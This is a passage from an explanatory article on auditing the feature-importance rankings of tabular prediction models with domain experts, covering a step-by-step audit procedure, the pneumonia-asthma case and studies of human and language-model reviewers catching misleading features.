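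Analysts can also estimate some effects from observational data. Moler Zapata (2024), in *An approach for combining clinical judgment*, compared emergency surgery for acute appendicitis with other strategies in patients who had several long-term conditions. The other strategies led to better outcomes, and the size of the benefit differed between groups of patients. The study used instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that influences which treatment patients get and affects their outcome only through that treatment. One example might be how readily a hospital operates. The data can't prove that the factor has no other effect on outcomes, so someone who knows the hospitals has to judge whether that is plausible. The method therefore makes expert knowledge more necessary, and the study combines the data with clinical judgement.

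The most damaging objection to these audits is that experts can all share the same mistaken belief, and can think of a plausible story for almost any ranking, as the storm forecasters could. They might also reject a real discovery because it is unfamiliar. An audit can allow for this by treating disagreement between the experts and the model as a reason to investigate, without assuming that the experts are right. Mengaldo (2025), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, recommends something similar for scientific research, where agreement supports trust in a model and disagreement can lead to new knowledge. But Mengaldo assumes that the model is causal and at least about as accurate as the best existing methods. Few tabular models meet that standard, so an expert's agreement is a weaker reason to trust them.

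The argument holds as long as experts know some relevant facts that the table lacks, even if they are wrong about other things. In the subscription example, colleagues supplied such facts when they explained the discounts and bug reports.

### The procedure

An audit can run as follows:

1. The analysts state which decision the ranking might influence. They also retrain the model several times to check that the ranking is stable enough to be worth reviewing.
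2. Each expert separately writes down which features should matter, and whether a higher value should raise or lower the outcome. Nobody shows them the ranking yet.
3. The experts sketch a causal diagram together. They include causes that are missing from the table and note which features come after the outcome.
4. The analysts reveal the ranking and the direction of each feature's effect on the predictions. For each top feature, the experts either name a mechanism by which it could change the outcome or mark it as a suspected proxy.
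5. The analysts test the suspects by refitting the model without them and by checking its predictions for new years and places.
6. The group decides whether to keep each feature for prediction, bar it from guiding action, or send it for an experiment. A feature can stay in the model and still be off limits as a basis for action.

Experts who write down their expectations before seeing a ranking will find it harder to justify the ranking in hindsight. Doing so also draws attention to features they expected near the top but didn't find there.

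An explanation of why a feature matters is useful if it is specific enough to test. For example, "our customers walk here, so fewer come when it rains" implies that rain should affect sales less at a branch with covered parking, which the analysts can check. "Rain affects our sales" gives no reason for the effect, so it doesn't lead to a prediction like this.

The tests in step 5 can expose a proxy but can't prove that a feature is a driver. If the model predicts equally well without a suspected proxy, the analysts can delete that feature. If the feature improves predictions only for places in the training data, it probably stood in for location, like the early sunlight in the crop study. But a proxy can improve predictions everywhere, as humidity did in the simulated maize harvests. Even when a feature passes every test, the experts therefore still need a mechanism, and preferably an experiment,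 to show that it is a driver.

### A worked example

Suppose a furniture factory uses a model to predict the share of panels with varnish faults each day. Its manager sees outdoor humidity at the top of the ranking and wants to buy dehumidifiers. The analysts ask two varnishers and a shift supervisor what should matter before showing them the ranking. The three name line speed, the age of the varnish and the share of temporary workers. The last of these isn't in the table.

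| Feature | Importance (drop in R²) | Higher values predict | Experts expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor humidity | 0.21 | More faults | No effect |
| Line speed | 0.14 | More faults | More faults |
| Inspectors on duty | 0.09 | More faults | No effect |
| Age of the varnish | 0.02 | More faults | More faults |

The group marks humidity as a suspected proxy for temporary workers. Humidity could matter directly, because varnish dries slowly in damp air, but the varnishers point out that they work in a sealed, air-conditioned hall. The supervisor adds that the most humid months are July and August, when temporary workers cover for staff on holiday.

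The analysts get the share of temporary workers from payroll records and refit the model. They test it on the following year, and at a second factory where staff take their holidays in the dry season:

| Features in the model | R², following year | R², second factory |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Without humidity | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| With humidity and temporary workers | 0.53 | 0.44 |
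| With temporary workers, without humidity | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Deleting humidity from the original table makes next year's predictions much worse, so an analyst who stopped there might conclude that humidity matters. Once the table includes temporary workers, humidity adds nothing in the first factory and makes predictions slightly worse in the second.

The group then decides what to do about each feature:

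- **Humidity** can stay in the forecast if payroll data arrive too late to use, but it is no reason to buy dehumidifiers. A few weeks of indoor readings would show whether the air conditioning copes on the dampest days.
- **Inspectors** find faults and don't cause them. Sending inspectors home would reduce the number of recorded faults without improving the furniture, so the group bars this feature from guiding action.
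- **Line speed** has a believable mechanism, since faster panels get a less even coat. But the factory also speeds up the line when orders pile up and everyone is rushed. The group sends it for an experiment in which the supervisor sets the speed at random each morning.
- **Temporary workers** may cause faults through lack of practice, or the factory may simply hire them at busy times. The factory could train a random half of them before they start and compare the results.
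- **The age of the varnish** scores low because the factory throws varnish away after three days, so its age hardly varies. The low score is no evidence that older varnish would be safe to use.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known case of this kind began in the mid-1990s, when a project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

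A simpler model trained on the same data produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked the doctors about this rule at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk, so patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that patients with asthma also often seek help sooner. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent these patients home.

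The team used logistic regression instead of a neural network. The regression model had learned the same thing about asthma, but the team could easily correct the weight. They could have fixed the neural network too, for example by deleting the asthma column, but they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which has 46 features for 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. They trained an additive model with one curve per feature and ten terms for pairs of features. On 4,352 test patients, its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here.

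The curves again showed asthma lowering the risk. They also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but they call for further investigation before anyone changes the model. Another curve revealed a quirk in the heart rate records. The recorded rate was 0 for 91% of patients and never between 40 and 120, apparently because staff entered normal rates as 0.

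A ranking of absolute scores would probably not have revealed the asthma problem, because doctors expect asthma to matter and would have had no reason to question a high score. The sign of the effect revealed it, so experts should write down the direction of each feature's effect as well as the feature itself.

Finding the problem was easier than fixing it. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. If the term is deleted, the model treats patients with asthma like otherwise similar patients, which still understates their risk if they stay at home. Redrawing it requires knowing how much asthma raises the risk without intensive care, which can't be determined from the data. To measure this, a hospital would have to withhold intensive care from randomly chosen patients with asthma, which would be unethical. In a case like this, the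 group can bar the feature from guiding decisions but can't request an experiment to measure its effect.

The story shows that doctors can supply the missing explanation for a strange pattern when someone points it out. We don't know how often they would notice one themselves, because nobody counted the patterns they missed or wrongly questioned.

### Comparing clinicians' rankings with the data

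Expert-augmented machine learning, a method published in 2020, makes this comparison systematic. It works in four steps:

1. Train boosted trees and turn their branches into rules, such as "younger than 10 and taking fewer than 30 breaths a minute". Each rule defines a group of patients. A lasso then keeps only the most useful rules.
2. Show clinicians a summary of each group next to a summary of all patients, and ask whether the group's risk is higher or lower.
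3. Rank the rules by the clinicians' average answer, and again by how often the outcome occurred in each group.
4. Remove the rules on which the two rankings disagree most, or reduce their weight, and refit the model.

The measure of disagreement for rule $r$ is

$$d_r = \frac{R_r^{\text{data}} - R_r^{\text{experts}}}{s_r}$$

where the $R$ terms are the rule's places in the two rankings and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' answers. Dividing by $s_r$ gives more weight to rules on which the clinicians agree with one another.

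The inventors of the method tested it with 15 clinicians and 126 rules for predicting death in hospital from intensive-care records. The clinicians agreed with the data in most cases. The researchers studied the rules with the largest disagreements and found a miscoded variable and a hidden confounder. Filtering the rules by disagreement also improved predictions on new data and allowed the model to learn from fewer patients.

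A later test found a much smaller benefit. In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when doctors could safely remove a child's breathing tube, using records of 1,436 intubations from two children's intensive care units. The model had 46 rules, which 25 clinicians reviewed in a median of about 20 minutes.

At the hospital that supplied the training data, removing the three most disputed rules changed the AUC from 0.817 to 0.814, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the other hospital, the AUC rose from 0.791 to 0.799. That improvement was statistically significant, but Digitale and colleagues consider it unlikely to matter to patients. They tried seven versions of the method without a separate dataset for choosing among them, so the best result is probably slightly overstated. The review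 uncovered no major errors in the data.

The most disputed rule shows how hard it is to tell whether the data or the clinicians are right. It described children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours and were less sedated than average. None of these children in the training data had their breathing tube successfully removed 12 hours later, so the rule ranked 1st of 46 in the data, where 1 is the lowest chance of success. The clinicians ranked it 43rd. Dividing the difference in rank by the standard deviation of 0.65 gives a disagreement of about −65.

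Digitale and colleagues think the clinicians may have misread the question and imagined children whose doctors had judged them ready after 12 hours. The rule meant only that the children still had a tube at that point. But the success rate in this group was 20% in the first hospital's test data and 40% at the second hospital, so the training figure of zero was unreliable. Removing the rule was therefore reasonable even if the clinicians misunderstood the question.

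The survey's wording also limits what the method can find. Respondents judge how likely an outcome is, not what would happen if someone changed a feature. A doctor who knows that patients with asthma get excellent care could correctly answer that fewer of them die. That answer would match the data, so the confounder would remain hidden. To catch it, the survey would also need a question about why the risk is higher or lower.

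Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used expert review on a larger scale in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*. Their model warns intensive-care staff when a patient's circulation or breathing is about to become unstable. They extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest and used a lasso to reduce these to 389. After clinicians reviewed the rules and the researchers retrained the model, 180 remained.

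The F1 score combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of events the model catches. On test patients from the same hospital, it rose from 0.48 for the full set of rules to 0.52 after the lasso and 0.56 after the review. On American hospital records, the final model scored 0.53, and the random forest scored 0.48 with its alert threshold tuned for F1.

The final model issued few false alarms but caught only 1,045 of 2,529 events in the American data, with a median warning of 20 minutes. The tuned forest caught 1,109, with a median warning of 40 minutes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the experts' rules were conservative. It is unclear how much of the improvement in the American data came from the experts, because the study compared the final model there with the forest, not with the 389 rules before the review.

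### Matching rankings with experts and guidelines

Researchers can also ask experts to rate the features directly and then measure how closely a model's ranking agrees with those ratings. *Evaluating Explanatory Capabilities of Machine Learning Models in Medical Diagnostics* (Bobes-Bascarán, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues, 2024) did this with models that predicted whether patients with pancreatic cancer got chemotherapy, as 117 of the 181 patients in the study did. A panel of oncologists rated each feature's relevance from 1 (high) to 3 (low), and the researchers derived a second set of ratings from medical guidelines.

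They gave a feature 3 points for a rating of 1, 2 points for a rating of 2, 1 point for a rating of 3, and none if it had no rating. They did the same for the importance scores and compared the two lists with the weighted Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{\sum_j \min(a_j, b_j)}{\sum_j \max(a_j, b_j)}$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the points for feature $j$ in the two lists. An index of 1 means that the lists are identical. With five features (age, cancer stage, tumour size, lymph nodes and spread to other organs), SHAP gave the XGBoost model's features 3, 3, 2, 1 and 2 points. The oncologists' ratings were worth 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3 points. The smaller numbers in each pair add up to 9 and the larger ones to 13, so the index is 9/13, or 0.69.

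Agreement between the XGBoost rankings and the oncologists fell as the number of features grew:

| Number of features | Permutation and oncologists | SHAP and oncologists | Guidelines and oncologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 14 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 27 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The models were too inaccurate for these figures to mean much. Their accuracy ranged from 51% to 66%, and predicting chemotherapy for every patient in the table would have been 65% accurate. A model that hardly predicts the outcome can produce a ranking that disagrees with the oncologists just because it has learned very little.

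A feature can mislead even when the models and the experts agree that it matters. The year of diagnosis scored high in several models, and the oncologists rated it highly relevant, although it rated low under the guidelines. Nobody can change the year a patient was diagnosed, and it probably stands in for changes in treatment over time or for which hospitals supplied the records in a given year. The oncologists also gave top ratings to three features that depend on the treatment, such as whether it succeeded. Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues removed these from the 14-feature table but left them in the largest one. A causal diagram would have shown that they come too late to influence the choice of treatment.

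A single index can't distinguish these cases, so it is better to look at the individual features on which the lists disagree. *LLM4CKD* (2026), a study of screening for chronic kidney disease, also compares a SHAP ranking with established risk factors. It uses language models to screen patients but calculates the SHAP values for a separate model trained on the same data. The comparison can therefore show whether the separate model uses sensible features, but not which features the language models rely on.

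### Language models in the expert's place

Experts are expensive and busy, so researchers have tried asking language models to audit models instead. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) gave GPT-4 the curves of a pneumonia model one at a time and asked for patterns that seemed surprising or contrary to cause and effect. The asthma story was already famous, so GPT-4 could have learned from its training data what kind of problem to look for.

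Later systems try to make the review more critical. *LLM-FS-Agent* (2025) assigns roles to language models. After an initial assessment of a feature's importance, a refiner revises it using summary statistics, a challenger offers one or two counterarguments and its own score, and a judge makes the final decision. The roles resemble a panel of experts, but if one model plays them all, they share the same gaps in knowledge. The arguments are also about a feature's name and statistics, which may not show how an organisation came to record the feature.

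Lim and Yoon (2025), in *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering*, tested how reliably language models identify a dataset's key variables, their relationship to the outcome and the relevant cut-off values. Reliability varied significantly between datasets, although good suggestions improved predictions made from a few examples by up to 10.52%.

One reason is that language models may rely too heavily on a column's name. In *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to choose features from their names and summary statistics. On data about Parkinson's disease, the chosen features gave an R² of 0.712 with the real names and 0.296 with anonymous ones. But when they swapped the names between columns in a table of house prices, the R² fell from 0.886 to 0.542, because the model chose the wrong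 columns based on their names. A miscoded variable, like the one clinicians helped to find in 2020, could cause the same kind of error.

Ordinary statistical methods generally chose better features than Qwen, even when both chose the same number. Memar and colleagues also tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, which did better than Qwen but kept about twice as many features. Both models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. The test also measured only how well the chosen features predict the outcome, not whether they drive it.

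Liu and Yang (2026) tested a much stronger auditor, GPT-6 Astra, in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models on records from a trial of stroke patients, then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible jump in risk. GPT-6 Astra could enter patient data and see the predictions but couldn't look inside the models. They asked it to look for problems but didn't tell it that they had planted any.

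The language model audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, or 96%. A typical audit took 16 minutes. A conventional program found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which kinds of flaw to look for, so the language model had the harder task.

It also raised many other concerns. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 reports, and 60% of them failed the test the two had set in advance. Most of the failures described real but small jumps in risk, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model. Someone would have to check every report before changing anything.

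GPT-6 Astra was less successful at identifying which unexpected patterns were real. It listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered models, but only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. A simple statistical search reached 28%, although its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that also held in the training data, 33% of GPT-6 Astra's and 30% of the search's held in the later patients.

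A relationship can hold in later patients and still be spurious. The asthma pattern was a true pattern in the data, unlike the planted flaws, which were errors in the models. A language model could easily flag that lower risk for patients with asthma contradicts medical knowledge, and it might even suggest intensive care as the reason. To confirm that explanation, someone would still have to find out how the hospitals treated those patients.

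## How well expert review catches misleading features

An expert review is worth relying on if it flags misleading features, doesn't flag features that really drive the outcome, and leads to a better decision. A high catch rate alone doesn't show that a review is good, because a reviewer who flags every feature catches all the misleading ones.

Suppose the top ten features are seven drivers and three proxies. If the reviewers flag 60% of the proxies and 20% of the drivers, they leave an average of 1.2 proxies and 5.6 drivers. Proxies then make up 18% of the remaining list instead of 30%. If they flag half of each, the list gets shorter but the share of proxies stays at 30%.

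No study seems to have measured these rates for domain experts reviewing a tabular model's feature ranking. The intensive-care studies measured how well the models predicted after the review, not how many proxies the clinicians caught. The closest evidence comes from studies of data scientists, fraud analysts and people judging image models.

### How many planted problems reviewers find

In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave eleven data scientists a table of US census records and a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. Six of them used the charts of an additive model and five used SHAP. The task contained six common problems, and the participants answered a question about each:

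| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant columns | Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours cut at 30, 60 and 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Change over time | A question about using a 1994 model today | 10 of 11 |
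| Too little evidence | A request to improve the model from 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

In Kaur and colleagues' study, participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. That average overstates how well they did, because the questions almost gave away the last two. Participants spotted the four problems hidden in the data 11 times out of a possible 44, or 25%. The scoring was also generous, giving credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. Yet participants rated their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5 out of 7.

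Every problem was found by at least one of the eleven reviewers, which supports using several reviewers who work separately. Three reviewers picked at random would together have found 60% of the hidden problems on average, but 73% of such trios would have missed the duplicate categories.

Pooling reviews helps only if the reviewers miss different things. Three agronomists who believe that dry air harms maize would all have accepted humidity in the simulated harvests. The participants were data scientists who mostly didn't know the dataset, so people who work with census records might have done better.

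### Signals that nobody suspects

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a fault that the reviewer doesn't already suspect. They trained image models on pictures in which one class carried an irrelevant signal: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the model had placed in other classes. They called the model faulty if it then moved more than 85% of these pictures to the class with the signal, and sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

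They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of important pixels | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
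| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the rating of faulty models from 4 to a neutral 3, so people had some doubt but didn't reject the models. Only people who were warned and saw the concept scores rejected them. Concept scores can test a signal only if someone has named it beforehand. But the warning also lowered the rating of sound models from 4 to 3 in two of the four rows.

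The pixel maps could also wrongly suggest that a model relied on a misleading feature. For X-rays of hands that showed a hospital tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was between 0.65 and 0.81 for models that relied on the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 for models that didn't.

Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and say it is unclear whether their findings extend to other kinds of data. Misleading features should in some ways be easier to spot in tables, because a ranking lists every column by name, whereas a pixel map does not label features such as background blur. A global ranking also covers all the rows, but a reviewer using pixel maps can find a misleading tag only by opening an image that contains one.

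Tables are harder to check in other ways. A missing confounder, such as product need in the subscription example, doesn't appear in the ranking. A proxy can also look sensible, whereas most people can see that a hospital tag has nothing to do with bone age. The finding most likely to carry over to tables is that reviewers need a specific suspicion to test. Domain experts are better placed than this study's participants to supply one.

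### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. For *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five tabular datasets covering fraud, credit, home loans, income and the health of pregnant women. Reviewers saw a model's risk score and usually a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They decided whether each case was a risk and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

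The study compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in hidden features. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect and 1.5 would turn a 50% chance into 60%. Accuracy and confidence are relative to cases without an explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation:

| Hidden features filled in with | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
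| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values within a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from other rows (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values from other rows, each column drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar rows (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Rows whose predictions fall in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

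No version of the scores reliably improved participants' accuracy, but several made them more confident. Conditional values, which can assign importance to features the model never uses, raised confidence the most. The standard errors for accuracy are around 0.2, so any one version could still have modestly helped or harmed accuracy. Professional analysts were about as accurate as the other participants.

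Common technical tests of explanations didn't help predict which ones people would find clear. One such test measures how quickly a prediction changes when someone removes the top features. An analyst therefore can't use these tests to choose the explanation that reviewers will understand best.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues show that people can gain confidence from an explanation without making better decisions. Their study didn't test an audit, because they planted no misleading features and didn't ask anyone to look for them. A manager could similarly gain confidence from a ranking that experts have approved without making better decisions, so the experts should state which features they could not vouch for.

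### When explanation methods disagree

Reviewers often see more than one explanation of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use tools such as SHAP and LIME at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

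Most of the interviewees looked at which features came top, in what order and in which direction they pushed the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only features that are in the same position in both explanations. If one explanation lists income, debt and age, and another lists income, age and occupation, their feature agreement is 2/3 but their rank agreement is 1/3.

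One study compared six feature-importance methods on a neural network trained on records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features. Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Several measure how a prediction responds to tiny changes in a feature, while SHAP compares predictions with and without the feature.

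In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. The most common reasons were:

- One method had a better theory or was more recent (33%).
- One explanation matched the person's intuition better (32%).
- The person normally used LIME or SHAP for tables (23%).

Fourteen participants had run into disagreements in their own work. Seven of them settled these with personal rules of thumb, and five had no way to settle them.

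Choosing the explanation that matches intuition defeats the purpose of an audit, because the experts never discuss a ranking that contradicts them. Analysts can avoid this by choosing which score to use before they see any results, based on the decision it will inform. The interviews covered explanations of single predictions, but the storm forecasters found similar disagreement between whole rankings.

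### A story for any ranking

An expert's approval means little if the expert would have approved any ranking. Kaur and colleagues tested this in a survey of 197 data scientists, using the same census table. They showed 100 of them real charts. The other 97 saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important.

The scrambled charts lowered people's confidence in the model, but both groups were equally willing to use it, and about two thirds of all participants thought it was ready. The groups were also about equally confident that the explanations were reasonable, and few people in either group voiced suspicion.

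Some participants made up explanations for what they saw. One person with a scrambled chart wrote that a college degree, a full-time private job, marriage and being white pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense". In the earlier study, a participant noticed that income seemed to peak at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The badly filled gaps had caused that apparent peak.

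Part of the problem was that people didn't understand the charts. Only 1.9% could accurately describe what the scores in the overall ranking stood for. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model.

A later experiment on the same census data supports the same conclusion. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 119 practitioners into five groups and asked them questions about the data and a model. People with ready-made charts spent a fifth as much time as people without them, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive dashboards didn't solve the problem. Nobody saw scrambled charts, so this wasn't an exact replication. The group without charts also had to find or write code to get similar information, and the extra work may have made them think harder.

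The usual remedy is to have experts write down what they expect before they see the ranking. No study seems to have directly tested whether this helps people catch misleading features. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. In that study, 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists used SHAP to explore a table of Titanic passengers. The experts began with their own hypotheses and used SHAP selectively, while the novices relied on the charts to guide them.

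The novices answered 80.9% of the questions about the data and model correctly, compared with 74.2% for the experts, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. The questions also tested how well people had read the explanations, not whether they could spot a false one. Still, Naqvi and colleagues found that the experts' caution could make them rigid, and suggest mixing experienced and inexperienced people. A reviewer with firm expectations may overlook features outside them, so the group should also go through the top features that nobody listed.

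Any organisation could run another check using scrambled charts. The analysts give each expert the real ranking and a scrambled one, and ask which is real. Five experts guessing separately would all choose correctly only about 3% of the time. Experts who can't tell the two apart have no basis for vouching for the real one. Choosing correctly doesn't prove that they can spot a misleading feature, because a ranking with a proxy at the top can still look more sensible than a scrambled one.

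### False features that look plausible

Reviewers tend to question features that look odd, so a believable proxy can pass without discussion, as ad spend could in the subscription example. Even the crop models that failed in unusual years had credible feature rankings.

Kaur and colleagues included some plausible but wrong answers in their 2024 questions. In their example, a model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger on the Titanic would survive. Asked what would change the prediction, many people might raise the passenger's age to 70, since older passengers were less likely to survive. That wouldn't change this prediction, because the passenger is in first class, but a much lower fare would. Kaur and colleagues conclude that the charts encouraged people to settle for answers that seemed good enough.

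Adding a column of random numbers to the table shows how high a worthless feature can score by chance. The test for unreliable permutation scores used such a column as its baseline. But a proxy contains real information about the outcome, so it will normally score well above the random column, and this check won't expose it.

Analysts can test whether reviewers spot proxies by planting one. The furniture factory could copy its figures for line speed, add some noise and label the column "warehouse temperature". If the experts explain how warehouse temperature causes varnish faults, the analysts know that the experts' other explanations need checking too. The analysts must then remove the column and tell the experts about the test.

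Planted faults made it possible to count catches in the census table and the stroke models, but nobody seems to have tried this with domain experts reviewing a tabular ranking. A few planted columns would give only a rough estimate of how often experts catch misleading features. If they catch four out of eight, their true catch rate could be anywhere between about 16% and 84%. Warning them about planted columns could also make them more suspicious than usual.

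Testing a model under new conditions doesn't depend on how plausible a feature looks. In the simulated harvests, it exposed early sunlight but not humidity. Analysts can also test a particular suspicion. If they think temperature only stands in for the season, they can replace each day's reading with the one from two weeks earlier.

Take the earlier invented site, with its standard deviations of 8 degrees for normal temperature and 3 degrees for daily departures. Assume that the season follows a smooth yearly wave and that the departures don't last for two weeks. Temperature alone then accounts for these shares of the variation in the outcome:

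| What the outcome follows | Today's temperature | Temperature two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| The season only | 88% | 83% |
| The day's actual temperature | 100% | 72% |

An out-of-date weather reading loses little of its predictive value if it only stands in for the season, but much more if the day's weather has a real effect.

### When the expert is wrong

Experts can also reject a real effect because they have never heard of it. In 2019, Ham and colleagues analysed the importance scores of a model that forecasts El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean. They identified a previously unreported early sign of one type of El Niño, according to Tesch, Kollet and Garcke's *Variant Approach for Identifying Spurious Relations That Deep Learning Models Learn* (2021). Reviewers who accepted only known mechanisms would have had to reject this finding, although it isn't a documented case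 of experts rejecting a correct result.

Tesch and colleagues propose a test for situations like this, in which even experts don't know the true relations:

1. Change the prediction task in a way that should leave real relations the same, or shift them in a known way.
2. Train the model again on the new task and recalculate the importance scores.
3. Flag any input whose score doesn't behave as expected.

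They measure the difference between an input's original score $d$ and its new score $d'$ as

$$\frac{|d-d'|}{|d|+|d'|+0.001}$$

and flag the input if the result is above 0.5. This happens when one score is more than about three times the other.

Researchers first predicted rain at one place in Europe from maps of atmospheric pressure on a 60 by 60 grid of points around it. They then changed the task in three ways: training on random samples of the data, enlarging the grid to 80 by 80, and predicting rain at eight nearby places.

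A small neural network gave high importance to points at the edge of the grid, which are too far away to matter much. Training on random samples didn't expose this error, but enlarging the grid did, because the same points lost their importance once they were no longer at the edge. In a larger network, enlarging the grid exposed a checkerboard pattern caused by the network's design. Analysts often check a ranking by retraining the model on samples of the same data, but this can miss errors that changing the task reveals.

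The method also raised false alarms. In another task, Tesch and colleagues predicted the water level at a point in a river from levels at 30 points along it two days earlier. When they moved the target upstream or downstream, the important points should have moved with it. For a neural network, the test wrongly flagged many distant points that had correctly scored low, because two small scores can differ by a large factor. It also flagged a point just upstream that did matter, probably because water doesn't flow at the same speed everywhere. Comparing the importance maps by eye worked better than the test's formula.

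An input that passes a check isn't necessarily a cause. When Tesch and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict rain, enlarging the grid flagged only a few points as suspect, but predicting rain at nearby places flagged nearly all the points. The researchers could judge these results from their knowledge of the physics because the tasks were simple. The method's value is less certain for harder problems, where nobody knows the answer.

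The same approach could work for tabular models. A company could ask the experts which importance scores should stay the same for another branch, another customer group or a slightly different outcome, then retrain its model to check. If a feature the experts rejected stays important in every test, the company has good reason to include it in an experiment.
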